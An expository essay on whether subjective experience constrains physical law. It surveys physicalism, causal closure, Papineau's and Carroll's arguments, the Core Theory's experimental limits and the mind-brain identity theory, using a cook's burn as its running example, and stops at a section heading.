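# Is subjective experience a constraint on physical law, or one physical process among others?

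## What the question asks

Experience is what a mental state is like for the person in it, such as what it is like to taste coffee or be in pain. Both the philosophy of mind and the foundations of physics ask how experience relates to physical law. Physicalists hold that everything, including experience, either is physical or follows from the physical facts, so the basic laws of nature can be stated without mentioning experience. Their opponents hold that experience limits what those laws can be, or what anyone can claim to know about them. Physicalism has been the majority view among philosophers only since about the 1950s and 1960s, according to Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*. Before then, most philosophers seem to have been idealists, who take reality to be mental, or dualists, who take mind and matter to be two different things.

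Suppose a cook touches a hot pan. The hand burns, and the cook feels pain, pulls back and says "that hurts". A physiologist can outline these events without using the word "pain". Heat sets off nerve endings in the skin, electrical signals travel up the arm to the spinal cord and brain, neurons release transmitters onto other neurons, and new signals travel to the muscles of the arm and to the chest, larynx and tongue, which produce the sound. The first jerk of the hand is a spinal reflex and can come before any pain, so the words are a better test case. Mørch gives much the same account of an arm in an awkward position, and points out that a rough explanation of the movement needs no feeling at any step.

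Yet the cook certainly felt something. The pain might be some of that nerve activity under another name. It might be something further that the activity produces, a cause that the physiologist has left out, or what the matter in the nerves is like from the inside. Stating these answers exactly takes a few technical terms.

### Experience, law and dependence

The word "consciousness" also covers abilities such as noticing damage, reasoning about it and reporting it. Mørch calls these functional consciousness, and they give little reason to doubt that the world is purely physical. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it in 1974. The hurting in pain is phenomenal, while pulling back and speaking are functions. From here on, "experience" and "consciousness" refer only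 to phenomenal consciousness.

A physical law is a rule, in practice an equation, that takes the complete physical state of a system at one time and gives its state at later times, or the probabilities of various later states. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the positions and velocities of all the particles, and the laws of force and motion determine how these change. In quantum theory, an undisturbed state evolves by the Schrödinger equation, with no element of chance. When someone measures the system, the Born rule gives the probability of each outcome *a* as p(a) = |ψₐ|², where ψₐ is a complex number that the state assigns to that outcome. The physicist Sean Carroll sets out both rules for the particles and fields that make up a human body in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. The symbols in the equations stand for quantities such as mass, charge and field strength.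 The dispute is over whether the equations are incomplete because they have no symbol for experiences such as pain.

Supervenience is a kind of dependence. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first can't differ unless the second does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with David Lewis's example of a picture made only of dots. Two such pictures can't differ in how symmetrical or cluttered they are without differing somewhere in their dots. If pain supervenes on the physical facts, a second cook who matched the first atom for atom, in a matching kitchen, would feel exactly as much pain. The dependence runs only one way, since many changes in a brain make no difference to what the person feels.

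Physicalists mean that "can" in the strongest sense. They hold that physicalism is true of a world only if every possible physical duplicate of that world duplicates it in all respects. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects physicalism, but in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) he finds it plausible that duplicating a brain in the actual world would duplicate its experience too. He thinks this would happen only because of a psychophysical law, a law of nature stating which physical states go with which experiences. Under different psychophysical laws, a duplicate of the cook might feel nothing. So Chalmers and the physicalists agree about duplicates in the actual world but disagree about duplicates in worlds with different laws.

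Even the strong version is weaker than physicalism. Someone could hold that pain and nerve activity are distinct but occur together in every possible world, and so accept the supervenience claim while remaining a dualist. Most physicalists therefore add that pain is nothing over and above the physical facts. The meaning of "nothing over and above" is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses identity, realization and grounding, among other candidates, and describes difficulties with each.

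### Emergence and causal closure

Writers use "emergence" for two very different ideas. In weak emergence, lower-level laws completely determine a pattern, but the pattern is still real and worth describing in its own terms. Chalmers gives the example of gliders, shapes that travel across a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Few people would guess from the rules that gliders will form, but anyone with enough patience can derive them. Carroll describes weak emergence as a map, typically many-to-one, from fine-grained states to coarse ones. An enormous number of particle arrangements would correspond to "a person whose hand hurts". The coarse description is useful because it supports predictions, for instance that this person will be careful with the pan next time.

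Strong emergence would mean that the cook's body as a whole has causal powers that nobody could derive, even in principle, from the laws governing its parts. An electron in the cook's brain might then move differently from an electron in a rock, even if the fields immediately around the two were the same. Chalmers uses the term more broadly, for any high-level truth that nobody could deduce from the lower level, and distinguishes emergent behaviour from emergent qualities. Emergent behaviour would make some predictions of physics wrong, while a new quality might move nothing and so leave them all intact. The narrower, causal sense is more useful here because it separates the question of whether experience is something new from whether it affects how matter moves.

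Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The sound of the cook saying "that hurts" is a physical event, so by closure something physical, presumably in the cook's nervous system, was enough to cause it. Quantum theory may give only probabilities for some events. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, allow for this by saying that preceding physical conditions and laws determine every physical event "in so far as it is determined at all". On that reading, a pain that only changed the probability of a quantum event would violate closure, as would a pain that moved a neuron.

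The case for closure rests on particle physics and physiology. Mørch lists four positions on mental causation, and closure excludes only one of them. Interactionists hold that pain is non-physical and changes what the body does, which violates closure. Epiphenomenalists hold that nerve activity causes the pain and that the pain causes nothing, not even the words "that hurts". A third group holds that the words have two causes, one physical and one non-physical, each sufficient on its own. Physicalists hold that there is a single cause, because the pain consists in the nerve activity. An argument from closure to physicalism must therefore also show that pains have effects and that human behaviour does not have two sufficient causes every time someone acts on a feeling.

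### Three senses of "constraint"

The claim that experience constrains physics can be about theories, laws or knowledge, and an argument for one version may not support the others.

The constraint on theories is that a complete theory of the world must account for the existence of experience. A theory that had every atom in the kitchen right but implied that nobody had ever felt a burn would be false. Philip Goff makes a demand of this kind in *Quantum Mechanics and the Consciousness Constraint*. He concedes that the entities physicists posit to explain their experiments might satisfy it, though he would find that a strange coincidence. So a physicalist can accept the constraint. Carroll in effect does, since he treats conscious states as real phenomena with causal roles and expects weak emergence to account for them. Other physicalists reject it. Goff's example is Daniel Dennett, who argued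 that the public data of observation and experiment give no reason to posit subjective experience at all. Illusionists, who deny that experience in Nagel's sense exists, have to explain why the cook believes in the pain and talks about it, but they think nothing more needs explaining.

The constraint on laws is the claim that the fundamental laws of nature must mention experience. One way to satisfy it is to add laws and leave the existing equations alone. This is what psychophysical laws do: the cook's brain runs exactly as a physicist would predict, and a further law attaches a pain to what it is doing. The other way is to alter the dynamics, so that matter behaves differently when experience is present. Carroll, who does not believe in any such thing, shows what it would involve. One could replace the Born rule with

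p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ),

where Mₐ stands for some mental feature of the situation. Different probabilities could mean different rates for certain chemical reactions in the brain, and so in the end a different remark from the cook. Anyone who proposes this owes an account of what Mₐ is, how it changes over time and what the function f looks like. Added psychophysical laws can leave closure intact, but a rule like this one breaks it.

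The constraint on knowledge concerns evidence. Physicists believe their theories because of instrument readings, and a reading counts as evidence only once somebody has seen or heard it. A theory implying that experience does not exist, or is worthless as a guide, would therefore undercut the grounds for believing that theory. The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin has raised roughly this objection to wave function monism, the view that reality is fundamentally a field in a space of 3 × N dimensions, where N is the number of particles in the universe. Goff reports that Maudlin finds the view "empirically incoherent" because experimenters learn their results by perceiving objects in three-dimensional space, and it is far from clear that the theory contains any such objects. Defenders of the view dispute the objection. But a physicist who agreed with Maudlin could switch to another theory of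 particles or fields with no mental term in its laws, so one can accept the constraint on knowledge and still reject the constraint on laws.

These constraints are not fully independent. The constraint on laws implies the constraint on theories, because a complete theory includes the fundamental laws. Carroll's position shows that the reverse does not hold. Someone can also accept the constraint on theories but doubt the constraint on knowledge, by holding that the evidence for physics consists of public records and that experience is one more thing in the world to explain, like rain.

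The physicist Adrian Kent accepts something like all three, with unequal confidence. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he states without hedging that no account of physics is complete if it leaves out consciousness, since consciousness gives all the evidence for physical theories. His credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in new evolution laws connected with consciousness is only 0.2. The lower confidence seems right, because saying that experience moves matter is a much bigger claim than saying that it supplies the evidence for physics.

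### What counts as physical

The word "physical" is hard to define. The philosopher Carl Hempel put the difficulty as a dilemma. If "physical" means whatever today's physics describes, physicalism is probably false for reasons unrelated to pain, because today's physics is incomplete and, as Mørch notes, its two main parts, quantum mechanics and relativity theory, are inconsistent with each other. If "physical" means whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody knows what it will include. If the finished equations had a term for pain next to the terms for mass and charge, the cook's pain would be physical by definition, Chalmers could call himself a physicalist, and the dispute would disappear without being resolved.

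Some physicalists define the physical by present physics, on the ground that it is complete, or nearly so, in the respects that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the example of medieval impetus physics, which explained the flight of a thrown stone by an impetus inside it. That theory is false, but a world where stones did work that way could still be physical. So figuring in the physics that happens to be true cannot be what makes a property physical.

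Montero and Papineau propose another solution, known as the *via negativa*, which defines "physical" as "non-mental" for the argument about the mind. They add in a footnote that "non-mental" means "not *sui generis* mental", that is, not irreducibly mental in its own right. Otherwise physicalists would have to say that pain, which is clearly a mental state, is non-mental. Under this definition, the cook's pain can be physical if its ingredients are not themselves mental. Physicalism would survive the discovery of a new particle or a replacement for quantum theory, but a basic term for pain in the finished equations of physics would refute it. Mørch uses a similar definition but also requires the finished physics to be roughly continuous with present physics.

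Papineau and David Spurrett had appealed to physiology to show that non-mental effects have non-mental causes. Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer objected that this evidence brings back Hempel's dilemma, because present physiology does not account for every bodily movement and a future physiology might include the mental. Montero and Papineau reply that the argument does not require a full physiological theory of movement, only that long investigation of bodies has found no irreducibly mental cause. From this they infer that there probably are none. They grant that failing to find something is sometimes poor evidence that it is absent (never having seen bats in a cellar means little if one goes down only by day). A later paper, *The Via Negativa* (2010), contends that the induction begs the question in favour of physicalism. That may be so, but the objection concerns whether closure is true, and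 one can adopt the definition while leaving that question open.

Other objections concern the definition itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, élan vital, the life force of the vitalists, would be neither mental nor physical, so "non-mental" is too broad as a general definition of the physical. This matters little in a dispute about experience. A more awkward possibility is that some basic properties are both mental and physical. Russellian panpsychists believe something close to this. They hold that physics describes only what matter does, and that what matter is in itself is experience. The definition excludes them from physicalism, although they need not change any equations and some of them would like to keep the name. This drawback is only verbal, and the definition separates the parties by their real disagreement, which is over whether experience is among the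 basic ingredients of the world. From here on, "physical" means "not fundamentally mental".

Causal closure then has to be restated for panpsychism. If matter is in itself experience, every cause is fundamentally mental, and closure would technically fail. Panpsychists of this kind can still claim that the states and laws in a physicist's description suffice to fix everything matter does. The comparison below of the main positions uses this version of closure, and its closure entries for the three non-physicalist views follow Chalmers's classification, as Protevi (2016) summarises it.

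| Position | Constraint on theories | Constraint on laws | Constraint on knowledge | Causal closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism that treats experience as real | Accepts; weak emergence is to meet it | Rejects | Can accept: a physical pain can still be evidence | Holds |
| Illusionism | Rejects; only beliefs and talk about experience need explaining | Rejects | Rejects; the evidence is public | Holds |
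| Epiphenomenalism | Accepts | Accepts: extra psychophysical laws, same dynamics | Can accept, though experience has no effect on what anyone reports | Holds |
| Russellian panpsychism | Accepts | Rejects for the equations, which describe what experience-filled matter does | Can accept | Holds, with the gloss above |
| Interactionism | Accepts | Accepts: altered dynamics | Can accept | Fails |

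## The physicalist case from the known laws of physics

The philosopher David Papineau gets from causal closure to physicalism by adding two premises. Applied to experience, the version of his argument in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* runs as follows:

1. Experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical event has complete physical causes, which either suffice for it or fix its chances.
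3. The physical effects of experiences do not all have two separate complete causes.
4. Therefore, experiences are physical events.

Physical events were already enough to make the cook say "that hurts". If the pain were separate from those events, the words would have two complete causes, and so would nearly everything people do because of a feeling. Premise 3 rules this out, so the pain must be one of the physical events, or at least not separate from them.

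Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, defines closure more strictly, requiring the sufficient physical cause to be "immediate". Without that word, an interactionist could agree that the sound had a sufficient physical cause in nerve activity, but claim that the nerve activity produced a non-physical pain, which then moved the tongue.

### Ways out of the argument

Epiphenomenalists deny premise 1. Frank Jackson took this view in the 1980s, and Chalmers defended it in 1996. Leibniz had also denied premise 1, holding that God had coordinated mind and body so that they matched without affecting each other. Interactionists deny premise 2. They are now rare, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) names E. J. Lowe and Helen Steward as exceptions. Hugh Mellor and Thomas Kroedel deny premise 3 and accept that the cook's words have two causes.

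An event can have two sufficient causes, as in Papineau's example of a man struck at the same moment by a bullet and a bolt of lightning, each enough to kill him. But that is a coincidence, and if pain were a second cause of behaviour, such coincidences would happen constantly in everyone. Something would have to ensure that a sufficient physical cause was present every time a feeling produced an action, and nobody has a plausible mechanism for this. Epiphenomenalism is odd in a similar way, because it requires effects that never cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the lack of other known examples in nature against both views. This is some reason for doubt, but a weak one for anyone who already thinks experience is unlike everything else in nature.

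Russellian panpsychists can accept all three premises if closure is read in the way that allows for their view. The argument then shows that the pain is among the things the physicist describes. It doesn't show what those things are in themselves, and panpsychists hold that their intrinsic nature involves experience. So the causal argument is mainly an argument against dualism.

Physicalists also disagree about how much the argument establishes. An octopus or an android might feel pain without having anything much like a human brain. If so, pain can't be identical with one type of human nerve activity. Many physicalists therefore hold that nerve activity realizes pain, meaning that it guarantees pain in every possible world, though other physical states could do so too. Jaegwon Kim objected that pain would then still be a different property from the nerve activity, so the cook's words would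 have two causes after all. The usual reply is that premise 3 should exclude only independent causes. If the nerve activity guarantees the pain, it is no coincidence that they always occur together, and no further mechanism is needed to explain it. This reply seems sound if the guarantee holds, but opponents of physicalism deny that it does.

### How scientists came to believe in closure

Closure is an empirical claim, and physicists have not always accepted it. Descartes thought that the total quantity of motion in the world, mass times speed summed over all bodies, never changes. Speed has no direction. A mind could therefore turn a particle in the brain from one path to another, at the same speed, and leave the total exactly as it was. Leibniz saw the gap and replaced Descartes's law with two others, the conservation of momentum and the conservation of kinetic energy:

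Σ m**v** = constant, and Σ ½mv² = constant.

The velocity **v** in the first equation has a direction, so if a particle turns, its momentum changes and some other body has to recoil. Leibniz also held that bodies change their motion only by colliding, and in such a world earlier physical quantities determine all later ones. He concluded from this closure that minds do not act on bodies, not that minds are physical.

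Newton's physics reopened the question of whether the mind can act on matter. It allowed forces such as gravity that act without collisions, and it did not limit how many kinds of force there might be. Newton's followers added magnetic and chemical forces and, in living things, vital and mental ones. For well over a century, interactionists could correctly say that a mental force broke no known law.

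In the middle of the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz used the conservation of energy, a principle his 1847 pamphlet did much to establish, to argue against the idea of a life force. In the retelling of Hans Driesch, a later vitalist, if a life force could suspend a body's weight for a moment, someone could raise the body without doing work, let its weight return and get work out of the fall. Someone who could repeat this forever would have a perpetual motion machine, which the conservation of energy rules out.

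But the reasoning excludes only forces that create or destroy energy. A mental force could behave like gravity, which stores energy as a ball rises and returns it as the ball falls. If K is the kinetic energy of the particles in a brain and U is the potential energy of the mental force, then K + U could stay constant while the force moved the particles. The phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of this idea. To conserve energy in this way, a mental force had to obey strict laws, since one that arose spontaneously would not reliably return the energy it took. Many Victorians worried about what this meant for free will.

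On Papineau's account, physiologists did more than physicists to end belief in special vital or mental forces. Over the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, they learned a great deal about how cells work, including nerve cells, and found nothing that required more than the basic forces that also act outside living bodies. By about 1950, only a minority of scientists still believed in special forces. Arguments for physicalism began to appear soon afterwards. J. J. C. Smart, for instance, argued in 1959 that mental states distinct from brain states would be "nomological danglers", attached to the rest of nature by laws but useless in explaining behaviour. Papineau takes the timing as a sign that philosophers were responding to evidence and not to fashion. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but it can't establish what changed people's minds.

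### Conservation laws are not enough

Some philosophers have tried to derive causal closure directly from conservation laws. Daniel Dennett argued that moving anything in the brain takes energy and that a non-physical mind has none to supply. David Lewis wrote that if anything non-physical affects the motion of particles, physics as we know it is "Not just silent, not just incomplete—wrong."

One critic of the short route, White (2017), argues in *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism* that the conservation laws do not support closure strongly enough to make its denial unscientific. One reason is that a system's energy stays constant only if the system is closed, and whether a brain is closed to influence from a mind is the point in dispute. Another is that a mind might act without adding energy or momentum. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* makes this second point and adds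 that cosmologists have at times questioned the conservation laws themselves. In the steady-state model of the universe, for example, matter continually comes into existence.

*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* contains a more elaborate counterexample. It describes a world physically identical to ours, including its laws, but with two ghostly substances added. Whenever a cue ball sends the 8-ball towards a pocket, the first substance would stop the 8-ball if the second did not block the first. Energy is always conserved because neither substance ever touches a ball. But the 8-ball would not have reached the pocket without the second substance, so on many theories of causation that substance is a cause of the ball reaching the pocket. Closure is therefore false in this world, even though every physical truth about our world also holds there. Gibb (2015), in *Defending Dualism*, uses a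 related idea to defend the view that mental events are relevant to what happens physically without causing any physical event.

The example of the ghostly pair shows that closure doesn't follow from physics by logic alone. Papineau agrees, and argues for closure by induction. Nobody has reason to believe the pair exists, and anyone who thinks that preventing a preventer is not real causation can dismiss the example.

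### Is the evidence only an absence?

Andrew Melnyk describes the induction in two steps. Scientists find that the best explanations of many particular physical effects include only physical causes, and then generalize to all physical effects. Neither step assumes physicalism. Philosophers sometimes call this the no-gap argument, because no one has yet found a gap in physical explanations that a mind is needed to fill.

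Dmytro Sepetyi is among those who think the physicalist case is weaker than it looks. Sepetyi (2017) complains that philosophers more often take causal closure for granted than argue for it. In *Dualism, the Causal Closure of the Physical, and Philip Goff's Case* (2024), Sepetyi contends that dualists have good ways to answer the no-gap argument and that, so far as it has any force, it creates nearly the same difficulties for the panpsychism in Goff's book *Galileo's Error*. In *Turning the Tables* (2023), Cucu surveys the neurophysiology of voluntary action and reports finding no research directed at whether a non-physical mind acts on the brain.

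How strongly the failure to find a mental force counts against its existence depends on how likely past research was to find it. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that there is such a force. If past research had a 90% chance of revealing it but didn't, the credence should drop to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. If the chance was only 10%, the credence should drop only to about 0.47. These numbers are invented, but the two sides differ over how high that chance was. Physicalists can reply to Cucu that a force can be discovered without a dedicated search. A force strong enough to set off nerve cells on its own would have spoiled a great many experiments that had nothing to do with dualism. The reply is much less convincing for a force that slightly altered a few synapses at the moment of a decision.

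Dimitrijević (2024), in *On the probabilistic character of irreducible mental causation*, argues that the usual case for closure works only against mental forces that accelerate particles. He describes an alternative in which the mind could act through correlations among neural events that physics does not account for. For example, two coins could each land heads half the time, as expected, but land the same way far too often. Such correlations would be harder for a physiologist to notice than a force, but they would still conflict with present physics, because quantum theory gives probabilities for combinations of events as well as for single ones.

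Another difficulty is that many philosophers of physics think there is no causation in fundamental physics. Its dynamical laws work equally well in both directions of time, and they connect the state of a whole region at one time with its states at other times, without picking out one event as the cause of another. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* argues that fundamental physics then supplies no examples of physical causes from which to generalize. Physicalists can avoid the problem by stating closure in terms of what earlier conditions and laws determine, as Montero and Papineau do, whether or not those conditions are called causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this change in response to another problem, and it seems to work here too. It also makes closure a claim about equations, which physicists are in a good position to test.

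### The Core Theory and its range

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues in effect that it is unnecessary to track every particle in a working brain, which nobody has done. His argument is about the particles themselves. The relevant theory, which the physicist Frank Wilczek named the Core Theory, combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) notes that experimenters have tested its equations under far more extreme conditions than chemistry or biology requires.

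Carroll argues first that the laws governing the particles in everyday objects are those of an effective quantum field theory, and second that the Core Theory is such a theory and agrees with all the data from everyday conditions. Within this framework, one could change the theory only by altering how the known fields behave or by adding unknown ones. He argues that altered behaviour would violate both experimental limits and basic expectations that follow from the framework, and that any unknown fields must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter. He concludes that, at this one level of description, physicists already know the laws underlying everyday life.

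An effective theory gives accurate answers at low energies whatever happens at higher ones. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) uses the example of Newton, who could explain the orbits of the planets without knowing what the planets were made of inside. Similarly, a physicist can calculate how an atom behaves while knowing little about its nucleus beyond the mass and electric charge.

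In quantum field theory this can be made exact. A field has a value at every point of space and time, and particles are small vibrations in fields. To find the probability of a process, physicists add up contributions from every possible history of the fields, each with the weight exp(iS), where S is a number called the action. Kenneth Wilson showed in the 1970s how to split the sum at a chosen energy Λ, the cutoff. Call the part of the fields above the cutoff φH and the part below it φL. Doing the sum over φH first gives

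∫[dφL][dφH] exp(iS[φL, φH]) = ∫[dφL] exp(iSeff[φL]).

Only the low-energy fields remain on the right-hand side. Any effect the high-energy physics has on them now appears in the numbers inside the effective action Seff, such as the masses and charges of particles. Experimenters can measure these numbers without knowing where they come from.

The effective action has infinitely many terms, which looks like a problem, since nobody could measure them all. For a single simple field, the potential energy is

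V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + c₅φ⁵/Λ + c₆φ⁶/Λ² + …

where m is the mass and the c's are plain numbers. The later terms have increasing powers of Λ underneath, so they matter less and less at energies far below the cutoff. At an energy E, the φ⁵ term is smaller by a factor of about E/Λ and the φ⁶ term by about (E/Λ)². Physicists can therefore leave almost all of the series out. This assumes that the c's are not enormous. Carroll calls that a "natural" expectation, one that holds in the cases where physicists can calculate them, and experiments also limit how large the effects could be.

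Physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity, but *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) explains that the Core Theory can include gravity because physicists do have a quantum version of general relativity that is valid at ordinary energies.

A theory's range of validity is the set of situations in which it should be accurate. The Core Theory should be accurate where gravity is weak, which in practice means far from any black hole, and where the energy transferred between interacting particles is below the cutoff. Experiments have confirmed the theory for energy transfers up to about 10¹¹ electron volts. (The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at 10¹³ electron volts, but each proton's energy is divided among many constituents.) Carroll puts the chemical reactions in living things below 10² electron volts. Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 electron volts, and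 breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6.

So brains are inside the tested range by a factor of more than a billion. With E at 10² and Λ at 10¹¹, the φ⁵ term above shrinks by a factor of 10⁹ and the φ⁶ term by 10¹⁸. The size of a brain doesn't matter, because the shrinkage depends on the energy per interaction, not the total energy. Even in a speeding bullet, each proton has a kinetic energy of only about 0.01 electron volts.

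Older theories did not indicate where they would fail. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity, for example, showed that it would fail for strong gravity rather than for very weak gravity or for objects spinning in a certain direction. An effective field theory does indicate where it should fail, provided that its basic assumptions hold. Steven Weinberg argued that any deeper theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, keeps widely separated experiments independent, and has particle-like excitations. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. Someone who wants experience to alter physics in the brain would therefore do better to question one of these assumptions than to look for an overlooked term in the equations.

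### Unknown particles and forces

The Core Theory could be right about the known fields and still leave out one that matters in brains. Carroll doubts this because of a property of quantum field theories called crossing symmetry. Suppose that an unknown particle X affects electrons in the cook's brain by exchanging another particle, Y, with them. Crossing symmetry relates the strength of that process to that of another, in which an electron and its antiparticle annihilate into a Y, which then turns into an X and an anti-X. So if X can affect electrons, colliding electrons with their antiparticles should produce it.

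Physicists could not detect X directly, but they could detect its effect on other particles. The Z boson, a heavy and very short-lived particle, decays faster the more kinds of lighter particle it can turn into. Physicists at CERN's Large Electron-Positron Collider used its decays to measure the number of kinds of neutrino, a particle that barely interacts with matter. They got 2.9840 ± 0.0082, close to the three in the Core Theory. Another kind of particle that interacted as strongly as a neutrino would have raised the figure to about four, a difference of more than a hundred times the margin of error. The measurement therefore excludes such particles with masses up to half that of the Z, or about 4 × 10¹⁰ electron volts.

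A particle that interacted only as strongly as a neutrino would have almost no effect on the body. About ten trillion neutrinos pass through each square centimetre near the Earth every second, but only about one of those that pass through a person in a lifetime will interact with an atom in the body. A particle that helped to produce the words "that hurts" would have to interact far more.

Particles heavier than about 10¹¹ electron volts could be out of reach of present colliders. But their total mass can't exceed that of the dark matter astronomers infer from its gravity, which limits them to about three per litre at 10¹¹ electron volts, and fewer if they are heavier. A human brain would contain at most about four of them at any moment, among some 10²⁷ ordinary particles.

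The remaining possibility is a field whose particles are too elusive to detect but together produce a noticeable force over larger distances, as in gravity. Experimenters have looked for such a "fifth force" by measuring the pull between objects of different chemical composition. At ranges above a tenth of a millimetre, any new force must be weaker than gravity. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism, so stray electric forces in the brain would overwhelm it. At the size of an atom, it must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

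These limits are strong, but they assume that the force from an object is the sum of the forces from its particles. Carroll admits that a force could depend on how the particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles would not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little reason to, though a dualist might well see more. Still, such a force would break the rule that a field at each point responds only to what is happening at that point, and the rest of the Core Theory depends on that rule.

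### Carroll's dilemma

For nearly everything in human biology, one part of the Core Theory is enough. This is quantum electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and electromagnetic fields. For energies below the cutoff, it fits on one line:

amplitude = ∫[dA][dψ] exp{ i∫d⁴x [ Σₙ ψ̄ₙ(iγ·∂ + qₙγ·A − mₙ)ψₙ − ¼F² ] }

The squared magnitude of the amplitude gives the probability of getting from one state to another, which is the Born rule. Each ψₙ is the field for one kind of charged particle, such as the electron or a carbon nucleus, with mass mₙ and charge qₙ. A is the electromagnetic field, and F measures its strength. ∂ denotes a rate of change, and γ denotes a set of fixed matrices. Given the state of the cook's brain and surroundings at one moment, the equation determines how that state evolves, apart from the chance outcomes of quantum measurements.

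Carroll's dilemma is that any theory of consciousness "will either modify this equation, or it won't." He means the dynamics in general, including the Born rule. A theory that adds mental features to the world must therefore either change the equations of physics within the range where experiments support them, or leave all physical behaviour unchanged. The logic is hard to fault, so the argument is about the drawbacks of each option.

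Anyone who proposes changing the equations must supply the details, as with the altered Born rule. Carroll also considers masses and charges that vary with a person's mental state, and asks what would then happen to the conservation of energy. He argues that appealing to strong emergence is another way of changing the equations. In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll complains that many non-physicalists are "weirdly cagey" about whether they mean to do this.

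Someone who leaves the equations of physics unchanged faces a different problem. Suppose that a physical state P completely determines a mental state M, and that M always leads to a behaviour B. For predicting behaviour, the chain P → M → B is then equivalent to P → B. The cook would say "that hurts" at the same moment and in the same tone even if the mental link were missing. Carroll concludes that such a feature can't be what people mean by consciousness, since they take their feelings to affect what they do. Panpsychists dispute that step because they think experience itself produces the effects that the equations describe, and Carroll has a further argument against attributing mental states to electrons. Although the equivalence of the two chains shows that M adds nothing to the prediction, it does not by itself show that M plays no part in producing B.

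The argument also has a limit when used against interactionists. Carroll acknowledges that his case for the completeness of the Core Theory assumes that the world is entirely physical, and that without this assumption "all bets are off". Collider experiments study a few particles at a time, so they do not directly rule out laws that take effect only in something as complex as a brain. An interactionist has to believe that electrons obey one set of equations in every experiment so far and another in brains. That is possible, but there is no independent evidence for it, and it is fair to expect interactionists to state the second set of equations.

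Carroll limits his claims. He expects physicists to discover new particles and forces, and he doesn't think that physics is nearly finished. The Core Theory doesn't cover dark matter, the Big Bang or the interiors of black holes. People also can't learn much about psychology or economics from the equations for electrons. Nobody has solved the equations for a whole brain, so the claim that they would yield the cook's words is an inference from simpler systems.

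Above all, Carroll does not explain how experience arises. "I don't really have any good ideas about that," he writes of how consciousness works. Even if every step of his argument is correct, it does not explain why the activity in the cook's nerves hurts. He thinks that is a job for neuroscientists and philosophers, and expects it to resemble explaining what makes something alive.

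## How physicalists describe experience as a physical process

Physicalists often take heat as their model of how something familiar can turn out to be a physical process. In a thin gas, molecules constantly hit the walls of the container, and their impacts produce the pressure P. Adding up the impacts gives

PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩,

where V is the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of each one and ⟨v²⟩ the average of their squared speeds. Experimenters had found that PV = NkT, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a constant. Together the two equations give

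½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT.

The temperature of a gas is a measure of the average kinetic energy of its molecules. In air at the surface of a 200°C pan, that energy is about 1.6 times what it is in a 20°C kitchen. Because temperature depends only on an average, an enormous number of molecular arrangements have the same temperature. The slogan "heat is the motion of molecules" is a little too simple because it leaves out radiant heat, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* points out. But the reduction is complete for gases, and physicalists hope for a similar reduction of the cook's pain.

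### Pain as a brain process

In the 1950s, several philosophers proposed that experiences are brain processes, a view now called the identity theory. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, U. T. Place, one of these philosophers, called this "a reasonable scientific hypothesis", like the hypothesis that lightning is a motion of electric charges. In philosophers' usual example, pain is the firing of C-fibres. But C-fibres are outside the brain and carry slow pain signals from the body to the spinal cord. Polger and Sufka suggest reading "C-fibres" as a placeholder for whatever neuroscientists eventually find.

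Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, insists that "is" here means strict identity. On his view, the cook's pain is a brain process, just as a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge. The pain does not accompany the process or result from it, because there is only one event. "You cannot correlate something with itself," he writes. The words "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning, so the cook can report a pain without knowing any neuroscience. People likewise talked about lightning for thousands of years before anyone knew about electricity.

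The objection Smart was least confident of answering is that, even if the pain is a brain process, the cook seems to pick it out by a property, its hurting, that appears nowhere in a neuroscientist's description. Smart replies that reports of experience are "topic-neutral", meaning they leave open whether the thing reported is physical. "That hurts" would mean roughly "something is going on in me like what goes on when something burns or cuts me". The cook would be reporting that brain processes are alike without knowing how they are alike, and Smart was not sure that people can do this.

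Chalmers objects that "something is going on" is either too broad, since the cook's heart is also beating, or covertly means "some experience is going on". Smart replies that the report concerns what typically goes on in such cases, and a heart beats at other times too. This rules out the heartbeat, but it is less convincing about the hurting, which most people would say is exactly what burns and cuts have in common.

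### Pain as a role

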